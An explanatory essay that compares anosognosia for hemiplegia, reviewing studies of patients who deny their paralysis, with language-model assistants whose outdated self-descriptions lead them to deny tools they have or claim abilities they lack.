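# Stale self-models: outdated body representations after brain injury and language models' outdated accounts of their own abilities

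## What a self-model is and how it goes out of date

A self-model is the stored information that a person or system uses to predict and report its own states and abilities. People use one when they judge whether they can carry a suitcase upstairs. A chat assistant needs something that serves the same purpose when a user asks whether it can open a spreadsheet. A self-model goes stale when the abilities change but the stored information doesn't. For over a century, neurologists have studied what may be an extreme case, in which people lose the use of one side of the body after a stroke but still say they can move it. Assistants built on language models make superficially similar mistakes about themselves, both claiming abilities they lack and denying abilities they have.

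Pia and Berti (2015), in *Anosognosia*, give a short exchange between a doctor and one such patient. A stroke in the right half of the brain had completely paralysed the patient's left arm and leg. The patient says that they are in hospital because they felt unwell, and that their left arm can move. The doctor asks the patient to reach for the doctor's hand with that arm, then asks whether the patient has done so. The patient replies, "Yes, I have," although the arm has not moved.

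Suppose a company puts an assistant on its website and connects it to a working search tool. When a customer asks for this morning's exchange rate, the assistant replies that, as an AI language model, it has no access to the internet. The customer tells it to search anyway, and it searches and gives the rate.

The patient who claims a lost ability and the assistant that denies an ability it has may both be relying on a self-description that used to be correct.

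### Body schema and body image

The idea that the brain keeps a model of its own body dates back to at least the early twentieth century. *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body* (Vallar, 2024) traces the word "schema" to the French physician Pierre Bonnier, who used it in 1905 for a spatial representation of the body and its parts. Six years later, the British neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes described the schema as a standard against which the brain measures every change of posture before the person becomes conscious of it. They called it "a postural model of ourselves which constantly changes". The schema could also include objects that move with the body, such as the feather in a woman's hat.

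"Body image" came into use alongside "body schema", and Vallar shows that many writers have treated the two as synonyms. Those who separate them usually say that the body schema guides movement and the body image is how a person perceives the body. A self-model includes both, plus beliefs about what the body can do. For example, someone may know exactly where their left arm is lying and still be wrong about whether they can lift it.

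Head and Holmes thought that each new movement altered the schema. If they were right, a body model that stays out of date for days needs an explanation.

### Anosognosia for hemiplegia

Anosognosia for hemiplegia is the failure to acknowledge paralysis of one side of the body (hemiplegia) after brain damage. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined "anosognosia" in 1914 from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". He had seen two patients, both with a stroke on the right side of the brain and paralysis on the left side of the body, according to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025). Most of the cases that doctors have described since then fit that pattern. The damage typically involves the parietal cortex, the frontal cortex and the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the side of the brain.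 *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) reports general agreement that the disorder comes from damage to a network of regions.

Estimates of how common anosognosia is vary widely. Pia and Berti put it at 20 to 50 per cent of hemiplegic patients with right-sided damage, Beccherle and colleagues at 15 to 54 per cent, and Simioni and colleagues cite studies as far apart as 13 and 58 per cent. Some of this variation comes from differing definitions. On a widely used scale that Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986, a patient who mentions the paralysis unprompted scores 0, one who admits it only when the examiner asks about the limb scores 1, one who admits it only after an examination has demonstrated it scores 2, and one who never admits it scores 3. Researchers who don't count a score of 1 as anosognosia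 get much lower figures, between 10 and about 32 per cent.

Reported rates of anosognosia also depend on how soon after the stroke patients are examined. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Vocat, Staub and colleagues followed 58 patients with weak or paralysed left limbs after a right-sided stroke. Within three days of the stroke, 32 per cent had anosognosia; a week later 18 per cent did, and at six months 5 per cent did. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019) describes an equally quick recovery in 29 patients who all had the disorder at first. Of the 22 whom the researchers could re-examine within a week, 15 now acknowledged their paralysis.

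Left-sided strokes make anosognosia even harder to count, because they often damage language and the standard test is an interview. Simioni and colleagues describe a comparison of two tests in 42 patients with left-sided damage. The interview was usable with only 20 of them and identified two as anosognosic. A test based on drawings of everyday actions was usable with 30 and identified 12. Anosognosia is therefore probably less specific to right-sided damage than is usually thought.

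Pia and Berti's patient is also a more dramatic case than most. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* reports that when its 29 patients were asked to reach out with the left hand, nine claimed to have done it, 13 said that the hand had not moved, and seven gave no usable answer. (Claims were more common when patients were asked to lift both arms, at 12 of 24.) So a patient can concede that the arm failed a moment ago and still deny being paralysed. Conversely, four of the 15 patients who had come to acknowledge their paralysis still claimed movements that had not occurred. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Formica, De Salvo and colleagues, 2022) describes a milder and patchier case in a 53-year-old teacher with a paralysed right side, who agreed that clapping was difficult but reported not much difficulty in washing her hands or drinking from a glass with her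 right hand. If people have a self-model, then, parts of it can be out of date while others are current.

### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what follows a stretch of text. Developers make one in two stages. In pretraining, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting a very large body of text, including web pages, books and computer code. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen dialogues and on rewards for the answers they prefer, to produce an assistant that answers questions instead of just continuing a document.

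After training, a language model's weights are usually fixed. Conversations with users do not change them, so whatever they encode about the world, or about AI assistants, dates from training. The developer can train and release a new version, but this does not update the old weights.

Anything more recent has to reach the model through its input. A deployment is a setting in which a model runs, with its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The operator, the company or person who sets it up, usually places a system prompt before the conversation. This text often states the model's name, the date and the tools available. A tool is software outside the model. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the software runs the search or opens the file, and the result goes into the model's input as text. The same model can therefore search the web in one product but not in another.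 Memory features also rely on outside software, which saves notes from one conversation and inserts them into later ones. Without such a feature, each conversation starts with no record of earlier ones.

A model's statement about itself can therefore come from its weights, which are always somewhat out of date, or from its input, which is current if the operator keeps it current. The assistant that denied having internet access might have had a description of the search tool in its input all along but still produced the denial that its training had made likely.

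### Four conditions for staleness

A self-model is stale with respect to some ability when all of the following hold:

1. The stored description was accurate of its source at an earlier time.
2. The ability has changed since then.
3. Nothing has revised the description to match.
4. The person's or system's reports still draw on the old description.

The word "source" is there to cover language models. A patient's old self-model came from the patient's own body before the stroke, but a language model may have learned its self-description from text about other systems. For example, many people correctly wrote that the early chat assistants mostly could not search the web. A model that learned from those pages and repeats the claim, despite having a search tool, never gained or lost an ability itself. Its description is out of date because it was written about earlier systems, as when a carmaker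 reprints last year's manual for this year's car. This use of "stale" will seem a stretch to anyone who reserves the word for things that were once true of their present owner, but it identifies a specific kind of error with a specific remedy.

The first two conditions are rarely in doubt for a patient with anosognosia, since the arm used to work and now does not. As for the third, these patients keep their belief despite the extensive evidence against it described in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021). They fail when an examiner asks them to move, they fall more often than other stroke patients, and doctors and the people around them keep telling them about the paralysis.

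The fourth condition is the disputed one, because it is a claim about causes. Patients may say that they can move because they still rely on a premorbid body model, formed before the stroke. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* offers an alternative explanation for claims to have moved, which is that patients might make up a new answer each time they are asked. Ten patients who had made such a claim repeated the task on a later day, and six gave a different answer. A stored belief should produce steadier answers, but these patients were recovering fast, and recovery alone would change some of the answers.

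### Errors that are not staleness

Many wrong statements about oneself don't come from an outdated self-model. The simplest other cause is ignorance. Someone who has never tried to whistle, for example, has no stored answer about whether they can. Another cause is miscalibration, a mismatch between confidence and performance, which can occur even if the estimate was never right. For example, a runner may have predicted every finishing time ten minutes too fast since her first race.

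A liar has the current information and says something else, like a patient who knows that his leg is weak but tells the ward staff it is fine so that they will send him home. Lying can be hard to tell from anosognosia at the bedside, because some patients who deny paralysis behave as if they knew about it. In *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, seven of the 29 patients, when asked to use the left hand, fetched it with the right or pulled the examiner's hand over to it. But Pia and Berti describe how cold water in the left ear, which stimulates the organ of balance, can make a patient admit the paralysis for a few minutes and then deny it again. Deliberate deceit fits badly with this finding, because it is hard to see why cold water would remove a motive for lying. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* reports a marked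 remission in all three of its patients who had been unaware of their paralysis, though the study had no placebo and the assessors knew which treatment the patients had received.

An invented explanation, which neurologists call confabulation, is a false account produced to cover a gap or a failure, without any intent to deceive. Pia and Berti quote an example from the Roman philosopher Seneca. A woman in his household suddenly went blind, did not know it, and kept asking to move elsewhere because the house was dark. Her belief that she could see may well have been stale, but she had no old record of a dark house to draw on. She needed that explanation only because her experience kept contradicting her belief. A stale belief and an invented explanation can occur in the same person, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

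### Two directions of error and three kinds of fact

An outdated self-description can lead a person or a language model to claim an ability that has been lost or deny one that has been gained. A man whose broken leg has healed, for example, may still say that it will not bear his weight. For AI systems, claiming an ability the system lacks is called overclaiming, and denying one it has is called underclaiming. Hemiplegia can only produce the first kind of error, because it takes abilities away. Language models can make both, and the outdated description may be in the system prompt rather than the weights, as when an operator switches off the search tool but forgets to delete the line about it. Not every overclaim comes from an outdated description. An assistant that promises to telephone the user tomorrow may be claiming an ability that no assistant in its training text had.

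"Can you do this?" is also ambiguous when asked of a language model. It may be about *skill*, meaning what the weights enable the model to do with text already in its input, such as translating Welsh or finding a bug. Training determines skill, and usually the only way to assess it is by testing. The question may be about *access*, meaning whether this deployment provides a search tool, a file reader, a memory or permission to send email. An operator can change access overnight without changing the weights, and the system prompt often lists it. Or the question may be about the *state of the present session*, such as whether the search has run, whether the attachment has arrived, or how much of a long conversation is still in the input. That state can change from one message to the next.

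An assistant can summarise a user's contract only if the model is good enough at summarising, the deployment includes something that opens the file, and the upload worked. An assistant that answers "I can't read documents" could be wrong about any of these, but old training text explains mistakes about the first two much better. Earlier models were weaker and earlier products had fewer tools, so descriptions of skill and access can easily be out of date. Training text contains nothing about an upload made a minute ago. If the assistant says it has read a contract that never arrived, it is more likely to have invented this than to be relying on outdated information. Information about a session can become outdated only during that session, for instance when the assistant correctly notes that the file is missing, the user attaches it, and the assistant keeps saying it is missing.

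## The old body model as an explanation of unawareness of paralysis

The argument for the premorbid body model hypothesis, as an explanation of some cases of anosognosia for hemiplegia, runs as follows:

1. Before the stroke, the patient's brain stored accurate information about what the body could do and how its movements would feel.
2. The stroke paralysed one side of the body but left much of this information intact.
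3. The stroke also damaged the processes that would normally revise the information, or overrule it, once the limb stopped moving.
4. When someone asks whether they can move, or whether they have just moved, patients answer from the stored information and not from the current state of the limb.
5. They therefore report the abilities of the body they had before the stroke.

Researchers disagree about much of this, partly because "stored information" can mean either a new prediction, made at each attempt to move, of how that movement will feel, or a standing belief that one's arms work. Either could be outdated on its own, and most of the experiments test only the prediction.

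### How someone can feel a movement that does not happen

Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), start from a standard model of how the brain controls movement. Suppose a doctor asks someone to raise their left hand:

1. The person forms an intention to raise it, and the brain turns the intention into a command to the muscles.
2. A copy of the command goes to a forward model, which predicts the sensations that the movement should produce.
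3. The hand goes up, and actual sensations come back from the skin, joints and eyes.
4. A further process, the comparator, checks the actual sensations against the predicted ones. If they match, the person simply feels that they have moved as intended. If they don't, the comparator produces an error signal, and the person may notice that something went wrong.

In this model, the feeling of having moved comes mainly from the prediction, and the actual sensations matter chiefly when they contradict it. Some support for this comes from healthy people, who tend to notice a difference between the movement they intended and the one they made only when it passes a certain size. This lets them make quick corrections without attending to each one.

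A working comparator should detect the large difference between raising a hand and not raising it. But if the comparison fails, the prediction goes uncorrected and the patient feels the hand go up. The prediction would have been correct before the stroke. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou therefore regard anosognosia as an exaggerated form of an ordinary tolerance for error.

Researchers who use this model disagree about which step fails. Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert proposed in 2000 that patients form the intention and the prediction normally, but information about the motionless arm never arrives, because the stroke has damaged the areas that process it or because the patient neglects that side. Anna Berti and colleagues think the stroke has damaged the comparator itself. They cite damage to areas of these patients' premotor cortex that help monitor movement. Their proposal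 would also explain the short-lived effect of cold water in the ear, which might activate what remains of the comparator.

Kenneth Heilman suggested instead that patients never form the intention to move. Without an intention, the brain doesn't predict any movement, so it detects no mismatch when the arm stays still. This might explain why patients fail to discover that they are paralysed, but it is hard to see how it could explain why some of them say they have just moved.

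### Whether patients still plan the movement

If Heilman is right, the muscles that normally help with a movement should stay inactive when a patient tries to make it. In healthy people, squeezing with either hand makes the chest muscles contract on both sides. In 1994, Heilman's group recorded from one patient with anosognosia and found that both sides contracted when he squeezed with his good hand, but neither did when they asked him to squeeze with the affected one. Berti and colleagues doubted the diagnosis, because the case description implied that he could still squeeze a little with the affected hand. When they asked a patient of their own to reach with a paralysed left arm, the muscle at the left of the neck and upper back became active, as it did in a healthy person. Each study had only one patient with anosognosia, and Jenkinson and Fotopoulou conclude that such recordings don't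 settle the question.

*The role of motor intention in motor awareness* (Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues, 2008) tested whether intending to move affects what patients think they have done. The researchers studied four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without, using a realistic rubber hand that they took for their own left hand. In some trials the researchers asked the patient to move the hand. In others the patient expected an experimenter to move it, or expected no movement. In the key trials, the rubber hand stayed still and the researchers asked, "Did your left hand move?"

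The patients with anosognosia were more likely to answer yes when they had meant to move the hand themselves. When they expected the experimenter to move it, they saw that it had stayed still and said so. The patients without anosognosia did not claim to have moved the motionless hand in any condition.

Inattention to the left side can't easily explain this result, because the hand lay in the same place whoever was supposed to move it. A general difficulty in noticing unexpected outcomes can't easily explain it either, since these patients noticed when an expected movement by the experimenter didn't happen. But each group had only four patients. The reported U of 16 is the highest possible for groups of that size, and means that every patient with anosognosia scored above every patient without it. A complete split in either direction has about a 3 per cent probability of arising by chance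 with so few patients, so the reported p < 0.001 looks too strong.

Another possible explanation is that people find it harder to admit their own failures than to acknowledge an experimenter's. A patient who said yes to save face would produce the same pattern of answers. To rule this out, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on what patients say.

When people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines tend to bulge into ovals. In *'Moving' a paralysed hand* (2012), Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues asked blindfolded participants to draw vertical lines with the right hand for 12 seconds at a time. Sometimes the participants only drew lines, and sometimes they were also asked to draw circles with the left hand or to imagine drawing them. A tablet recorded how far the right hand strayed from the vertical.

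As expected, the lines of ten healthy people became more oval when the left hand drew circles. The lines of all three patients with anosognosia also became more oval, by about as much, although their left arms were completely paralysed. These patients rated the circles they had supposedly drawn as good or very good. The effect was absent in five patients who were just as paralysed but knew it, and in two patients with motor neglect, who have the strength to move the left hand but tend not to use it. Imagining the circles made no significant difference in any group, so the patients with anosognosia must have done more than picture the movement.

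Patients who were only trying to save face would not have drawn bent lines, so these patients probably did plan to draw the circles. That counts against Heilman's proposal, at least for these three. Whether the plan caused the belief is less clear. The aware patients may have shown no effect because they knew that the left hand was useless and didn't try to move it, in which case the belief explains the plan. Garbarini and colleagues suggest that the aware patients' motor systems had "learned" the paralysis over time. But the aware patients had their strokes 25 to 60 days before the test, and the patients with anosognosia 28 to 62 days before, so time alone doesn't easily explain why only the aware patients had learned it.

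Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a study in which Jenkinson and two colleagues showed people pictures of a wooden handle, half pink and half yellow, at various angles, and asked which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it. Patients couldn't demonstrate the grip with a paralysed left hand, but because the hands are mirror images, the researchers could work out the correct answer from how the same person grasped a real handle with the right hand. Eight patients with anosognosia were right about 80 per cent of the time for the paralysed hand. Ten paralysed patients without anosognosia did equally well, and 22 healthy people did better than both groups.

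This supports the claim that information about how to use the hand survives the stroke. But it survives just as well in patients who know they are paralysed, so its survival can't explain why other patients deny their paralysis.

### What the body is usually like

The philosopher Glenn Carruthers's version of the hypothesis is about standing beliefs. *Types of body representation and the sense of embodiment* (2008) distinguishes between online and offline representations of the body. Online representations are of the body as it is now, and the brain constructs them from moment to moment, relying directly on current perception. Offline representations are of what the body is usually like. They are relatively stable, and the brain builds them up from online ones. If you are sitting with your legs crossed, you know their position from an online representation and their ability to carry you upstairs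 from an offline one.

Carruthers points out that people don't normally check before saying whether they are paralysed. They answer from what they know of their body in general. Patients with anosognosia do the same, but their general knowledge dates from before the stroke. Because some patients briefly acknowledge the paralysis and then deny it again, Carruthers thinks they must have access to accurate information about their body's present condition. An explanation of anosognosia therefore has to account for why this information doesn't change their view of what their body is usually like.

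An old belief that one's arms work could explain why some patients admit that the arm failed to move a moment ago but still deny being paralysed. They notice the failure without updating their general belief about the arm. This explanation fits less well with patients who claim to have just moved, because a general belief shouldn't be enough to answer "Have you done it?", which is a question about the present. An unchallenged prediction that the arm would move would explain their answers better. The two versions of the hypothesis may therefore apply to different patients, or to the same patient's answers to different questions.

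Carruthers has since used offline representations to explain an illusion in healthy people, in which a rubber hand comes to feel like part of one's own body. *Toward a cognitive model of the sense of embodiment* proposes that this happens when the online representation of the rubber hand matches an offline prototype of what one's body is usually like. If so, offline representations explain more than anosognosia. But the original case for offline representations came largely from anosognosia and phantom limbs, so treating them as independent support for the hypothesis would be circular.

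### Awareness that returns after criticism

The phrase "abnormal adherence to premorbid beliefs about the body" comes from Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. The main experiment compared eight patients with anosognosia and eight without, all within four months of a right-sided stroke. The patients first did an easy task, completing sentences with the obvious last word, and the researchers praised their answers. The patients then did a harder one, ending sentences with an unrelated word, and the researchers criticised them with remarks such as "You are not doing very well on this task." Before and after each task, the patients answered seven questions about what they could do with their limbs, which gave an unawareness score from 0 to 7.

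After the criticism, the score of the patients with anosognosia improved by about 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the others. Praise had no such effect. One patient who had insisted "I can move my arm, no problem" now said, "I don't think I can move this arm now, it feels weak." But when the researchers retested them one to three days later, the patients were about as unaware as before the experiment.

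Criticism of a patient's sentences contains no information about their left arm, so if it made patients more accurate about the arm, they probably already had some of the relevant information and weren't using it. That would fit Carruthers's view. But discouragement might also make people judge all their abilities to be lower, which for these patients would be more accurate about the arm. Criticism had little effect on patients' opinions of their own drawings, but the researchers checked this in only three further patients, one of whom had anosognosia. The experiment also had no neutral condition, and criticism always came after praise in the main group, although two extra patients who had the tasks in the opposite order improved in the same way.

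Besharati and colleagues also compared brain scans and found that patients with damage to the front of the insula or to the putamen became less aware of their paralysis after criticism than other patients did. The putamen is a structure deep in the brain that helps people learn from their errors. The researchers suggest that such damage weakens signals from the body, so that they have too little influence to change what the patient already believes. They present this as speculation, which it must be, because they had no record of what anyone believed before the stroke.

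A larger study, *Motor versus body awareness* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2016), points in a similar direction. It compared the scans of 70 patients with right-sided strokes. Anosognosia was associated with damage to a wide network that included the insula and the basal ganglia (which contain the putamen). In patients whose anosognosia lasted more than 40 days, the damage also extended further into the frontal and temporal cortex and the long nerve tracts. Moro and colleagues suggest that an "up-to-date" awareness of one's abilities may need cortical areas involved in inferring the body's current state. These findings fit the idea that the strokes damaged patients' ability to revise their body model. But scans show only where the damage is, not whether a patient's answer came from an old belief, and damage this extensive would impair many other abilities as well.

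### Levine's discovery theory

In 1990, the neurologist David Levine proposed the main rival explanation, which doesn't involve illusory movements or damaged comparators. He argued that people don't feel paralysis directly. A paralysed arm lying on a blanket can feel much like a healthy one. People discover the paralysis by trying to use the limb, noticing that it fails, and concluding that it is paralysed. A stroke that also takes away sensation on that side and makes it harder to think clearly can prevent this discovery. Until they make it, people continue by default to believe that the limb works.

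Levine's theory also involves a stale self-model. Patients say they can move because they used to be able to and have not yet discovered that they no longer can. Levine differs from Berti and Frith on why this belief persists. He argues that patients have too little evidence of the paralysis and too little ability to reason about that evidence, and that no special mechanism for monitoring movement has to fail.

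Some findings support him. In Besharati and colleagues' experiment, the patients with anosognosia were significantly worse than the others at sensing the position of their joints. In a 1997 study, researchers injected a barbiturate into a neck artery of people awaiting epilepsy surgery, which temporarily paralysed one arm without their realising it. Three of the four became more aware of the paralysis after trying to move the arm, and the fourth did so after trying again and seeing the result, as we would expect if they only had to discover the paralysis.

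But sensory loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for anosognosia. One of Garbarini and colleagues' three patients was still unaware of the paralysis 62 days after the stroke, despite having no measurable loss of touch or position sense, no visual field loss, and a score of 29 out of 30 on a test of general mental ability. One of the aware patients had substantial loss of both touch and position sense.

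Levine's theory also has difficulty explaining the rubber hand experiment. The patients could see that a hand was motionless when they expected somebody else to move it, and the theory does not explain why intending to move it themselves made this harder to see. Anthony Marcel and colleagues found something similar in 2004 by changing the wording of a question. Some patients overestimated how well they could walk "in your present state", but answered more accurately when the examiner asked how well he himself would walk in their state. Both questions require the same knowledge of the patient's condition, so these patients seem to have discovered it already.

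A defender of Levine can reply that the theory requires a combination of impairments, so a patient without one of them doesn't refute it. The patient with normal sensation did poorly on tests of attention to the left side of space, which might have kept the patient from discovering the paralysis. But several patients who were aware of their paralysis did poorly on the same tests. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou think direct tests have gone against the theory, and it does look inadequate as a general explanation. Levine may still be right that the old belief is the default and persists until evidence removes it, but he seems to have been wrong that patients keep it only because the evidence hasn't reached them.

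### Phantom limbs

Amputees are harder for the premorbid body model hypothesis to explain. Many people who lose an arm continue to feel it, and some can feel the missing hand open and close at will. If an old body model were enough to make people believe they could still move a paralyzed or missing limb, these amputees should believe it too.

The best evidence that amputees keep the old model comes from Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*. Earlier studies of monkeys had found that after an amputation, the part of the cortex that used to respond to the hand began responding to body parts mapped next to it, such as the face. Similar claims about human amputees relied on comparing them with other people, because nobody had scanned them before the operation. Schone and colleagues spent seven years recruiting people who were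 about to have an arm amputated, and three completed the study. They scanned each participant twice before the operation and again three and six months after it. They also scanned one participant after a year and a half and another after five years. They scanned sixteen able-bodied people over a similar period.

Before the amputation, the participants tapped one finger at a time or pursed their lips in the scanner. After the operation they did the same with their phantom fingers. The area of cortex that responded to the lips did not spread into the hand area. Six months after the operation, the activity pattern for each phantom finger still closely resembled the pattern for the real one, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.91. The researchers also trained a program on the scans from before the amputation to identify which finger was moving, then applied it to the last scans of the phantom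 hand. It was right about 90 per cent of the time for two participants. For the third, scanned five years after the operation, it was right 67 per cent of the time, but this participant already had poor control of the fingers before losing them.

Schone and colleagues conclude that this part of the cortex supports "a resilient 'model' of the body". They studied only three people, but their result agrees with that of Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), who in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* found a detailed map of the missing fingers in people who had lost an arm decades earlier.

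All of these people know that the arm is gone. Yet some amputees show the same effect that distinguished Garbarini and colleagues' patients with anosognosia from those who were aware of their paralysis. In a 1998 study, Elizabeth Franz and Vilayanur Ramachandran found that when amputees with vivid phantom movements drew lines with the remaining hand and "circles" with the phantom, the lines became more oval. So a person can have the old model, plan movements with it and feel those movements happen without forming a false belief about the arm or its movements.

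Amputees have much better evidence of their loss than paralysed patients do. They can see that the arm is missing and remember agreeing to the operation, whereas a paralysed arm looks the same as ever. But this can't fully explain why amputees recognise their loss and patients with anosognosia don't. Paralysed patients without anosognosia also have an arm that looks normal, and on the handle task they retained as much information about how to use it, yet they know that it doesn't move. Garbarini and colleagues argue that patients with anosognosia differ crucially from amputees because they have brain damage that prevents them from realising that the experience is false.

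Damage to the comparator alone would probably not be enough to keep a patient unaware of paralysis. An amputee who closes a phantom hand gets no sensations from real fingers but still feels the hand move. The amputee knows from sight, memory and other people that the hand is gone, and so does not believe the feeling. A stroke patient with a broken comparator should be able to use the same sources. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou accept that a failed comparison might explain why a patient does not notice a failure to move as it happens, but say that there must be further impairments if the patient also remains unaware of falls and other consequences of the paralysis.

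The hypothesis therefore needs a stronger third premise. The stroke must stop patients from overriding the old model with what they see, remember and hear from others, as well as with what they feel. It can't do this by making them unable to revise beliefs in general, because some patients acknowledge that a leg is paralysed but deny that the arm on the same side is. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest that the brain may have a separate comparator for each function it monitors. That would explain why a patient notices one failure and not the other, but not why a patient who accepts that the leg is paralysed can't be persuaded that the arm is too.

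## Why failed attempts do not correct the old belief

A patient with a paralysed left arm fails at everyday tasks many times a day. Each failure is evidence against the belief that the arm works, and a patient who has accepted that their leg is paralysed can evidently learn from such evidence. Perhaps the patient notices the arm's failures but gives them too little weight. Kirsch and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula and tested it on stroke patients.

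### How much a failure should change an estimate

Someone who thinks she is a good cook and then burns a dinner will probably think a little less of her cooking. How much less depends on how sure she was beforehand and on how much the dinner tells her, since anyone can burn a dinner in an unfamiliar oven. Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising beliefs in the light of evidence, expresses both as precision, the inverse of uncertainty. If the uncertainty about the old estimate (the prior) and about the evidence follows a bell curve, the new estimate is a compromise between the two:

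new estimate = prior + [evidence precision / (evidence precision + prior precision)] × (evidence − prior)

The last bracket is the gap between what happened and what the person expected. The fraction is the weight of the evidence, the share of that gap that the person closes.

In an example with invented numbers, a man rates his ability to put on gloves at 8 out of 10, then tries and rates the attempt at 1. If his prior has a precision of 4 and the evidence a precision of 1, the evidence gets a weight of one fifth, and his new estimate is 8 + 1/5 × (1 − 8) = 6.6. If the precisions are equal, the weight is one half and the new estimate is 4.5. If the prior has a precision of 1 and the evidence a precision of 4, the weight is four fifths and the new estimate is 2.4.

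An estimate of 6.6 is not irrational, since a man who has put on gloves every winter for sixty years has good reason to treat one bad attempt as a fluke. But a low weight on each failure can't by itself explain a belief that lasts for months. Under this rule the precisions add up, so after the first failure his estimate has a precision of 5, and the next failure moves the estimate a little less. Ten such failures would still bring it down to 3. A confident prior therefore delays the discovery of paralysis without preventing it. This fits most patients, who do come to acknowledge the paralysis. For anosognosia to last, failures must carry almost no weight, or the revised estimate must get lost before the next attempt.

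### Forecasts before and after an attempt

Kirsch and colleagues recruited 26 patients from stroke wards in London, all within four months of a first right-hemisphere stroke that had paralysed the left side. Eleven had anosognosia and 15 did not. The researchers asked them to do everyday two-handed tasks: putting on gloves, buttoning a shirt, or holding a knife and fork and pretending to cut a steak. None could do them.

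Each trial went as follows:

1. The experimenter put the object on the table, 30 centimetres to the left or right of the patient's midline.
2. The patient estimated, from 0 to 10, how well they could do the task "in your current state".
3. The patient had up to a minute to try.
4. The patient rated how well they had done it.
5. Straight afterwards, the patient estimated again how well they could do it.

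The estimates in steps 2 and 5 were prospective, and the one in step 4 was retrospective. The patient also rated their confidence in each estimate from 0 to 5. After a break of at least 20 minutes, the patient did a different task on the other side.

The researchers varied the side because many people with right-hemisphere strokes have neglect, a tendency to ignore whatever is on their left. They expected patients with anosognosia to be worse at noticing and learning from a failure on the left.

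Before trying, the patients with anosognosia gave much higher estimates than the others, most of whom expected to fail. After trying, most of those with anosognosia admitted they had done badly, and their ratings fell well below their forecasts (p = 0.002). Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the ratings fell about as much on the left as on the right. Doctors already knew that some patients recognise the paralysis only while trying to do something, which they call emergent awareness.

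In the new forecasts on the left, patients again predicted that they would do significantly better than they had just admitted doing (p = 0.003), and only three kept to the rating they had given moments earlier. On the right, most patients kept to their rating, and the average rise was not significant (p = 0.177). One patient who had failed to put on the gloves still claimed to be able to do it without help, explaining, "If we were at home, this would be no problem."

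A patient can notice a failure without revising their estimate of what they can do. They can answer "How well have you done it?" just by looking at the glove, but answering "How well could you do it?" requires them to treat the glove as evidence about themselves. The distinction also applies to language models, since one can ask a model for a forecast before and after it fails at a task.

The experiment is a poor test of whether the comparator is damaged, because a patient with a damaged comparator might feel the arm move and still see that the hand is bare. Patients who are asked only to raise an arm have no glove to look at, which may be one reason some of them claim to have raised it.

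The difference between left and right is less certain than the two p-values suggest, because one result can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. The right test is whether the rise was larger on the left than on the right, and that gave a p-value of 0.040 in ten patients. Each patient made a single attempt on each side, with different objects, so a few people who happened to find gloves harder to give up on than buttons could have affected the result. The patients without anosognosia were not a useful comparison because their forecasts started so low that they had almost nothing to revise. Their results therefore can't show whether they would have learned more from an unexpected failure.

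Kirsch and colleagues also interpret the second forecast broadly, as being about what the patient could do at home, at work or next week. But they asked only about the patient's current state, and the patient was the one who mentioned home.

### Measuring the weight of a failure

Nobody can measure the precision of a belief directly at the bedside, so Kirsch and colleagues used two indirect measures and compared how well each predicted the second forecasts made by the patients with anosognosia.

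One was the patients' confidence, which the researchers put into the formula above as if the ratings were precisions. The other was neglect, which they scored from two pencil-and-paper tests, crossing out lines and marking the middle of lines. For neglect, they replaced the weight of the evidence with 1 / (1 + neglect score). A patient with no neglect gives the failure a weight of 1 and adopts it as the new estimate. The worse the neglect, the closer the weight gets to zero and the closer the patient stays to the original forecast.

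For attempts on the left, the confidence model's predictions differed significantly from the patients' actual forecasts (p = 0.042), while the neglect model's did not (p = 0.674). The neglect model was also significantly closer to the forecasts (p = 0.008). On the right, neither model's predictions differed significantly from the forecasts. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that neglect affects how much patients revise their beliefs about themselves after a failure on the left, even though it doesn't stop them from noticing the failure.

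The paper also reports Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are on one hypothesis than on another. The Bayes factor was a respectable 7.0 for the claim that the neglect model was closer than the confidence model on the left, but only 1.8 for the claim that the confidence model was inaccurate at all. The data were about twice as probable if the neglect model was accurate on the left as if it was not, and on the right they barely favoured either possibility. With so few patients, the lack of a significant error is only weak evidence that a model is accurate.

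A more basic problem is that the neglect model can't explain why the same patient would learn from a failure on the right but not from one on the left, which is the result that made neglect look important. Each patient had only one neglect score, so the model gives a failure the same weight whichever side it happened on. To explain the difference, the researchers would have needed a separate measure of attention to each side.

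The neglect score also ran from 0 to 100. If the formula used that scale, a score of 9 would cut the weight to a tenth, and the model would just predict that patients with marked neglect repeat their first forecast. People often repeat themselves when asked the same question twice in a few minutes. Only the difference between the sides suggests that this tendency doesn't fully explain the patients' answers.

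Kirsch and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for why confidence did poorly as a substitute measure of precision. They argue that the brain sets precision through processes people cannot report on, so patients' stated certainty need not match it. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can always replace a substitute measure that fails with another.

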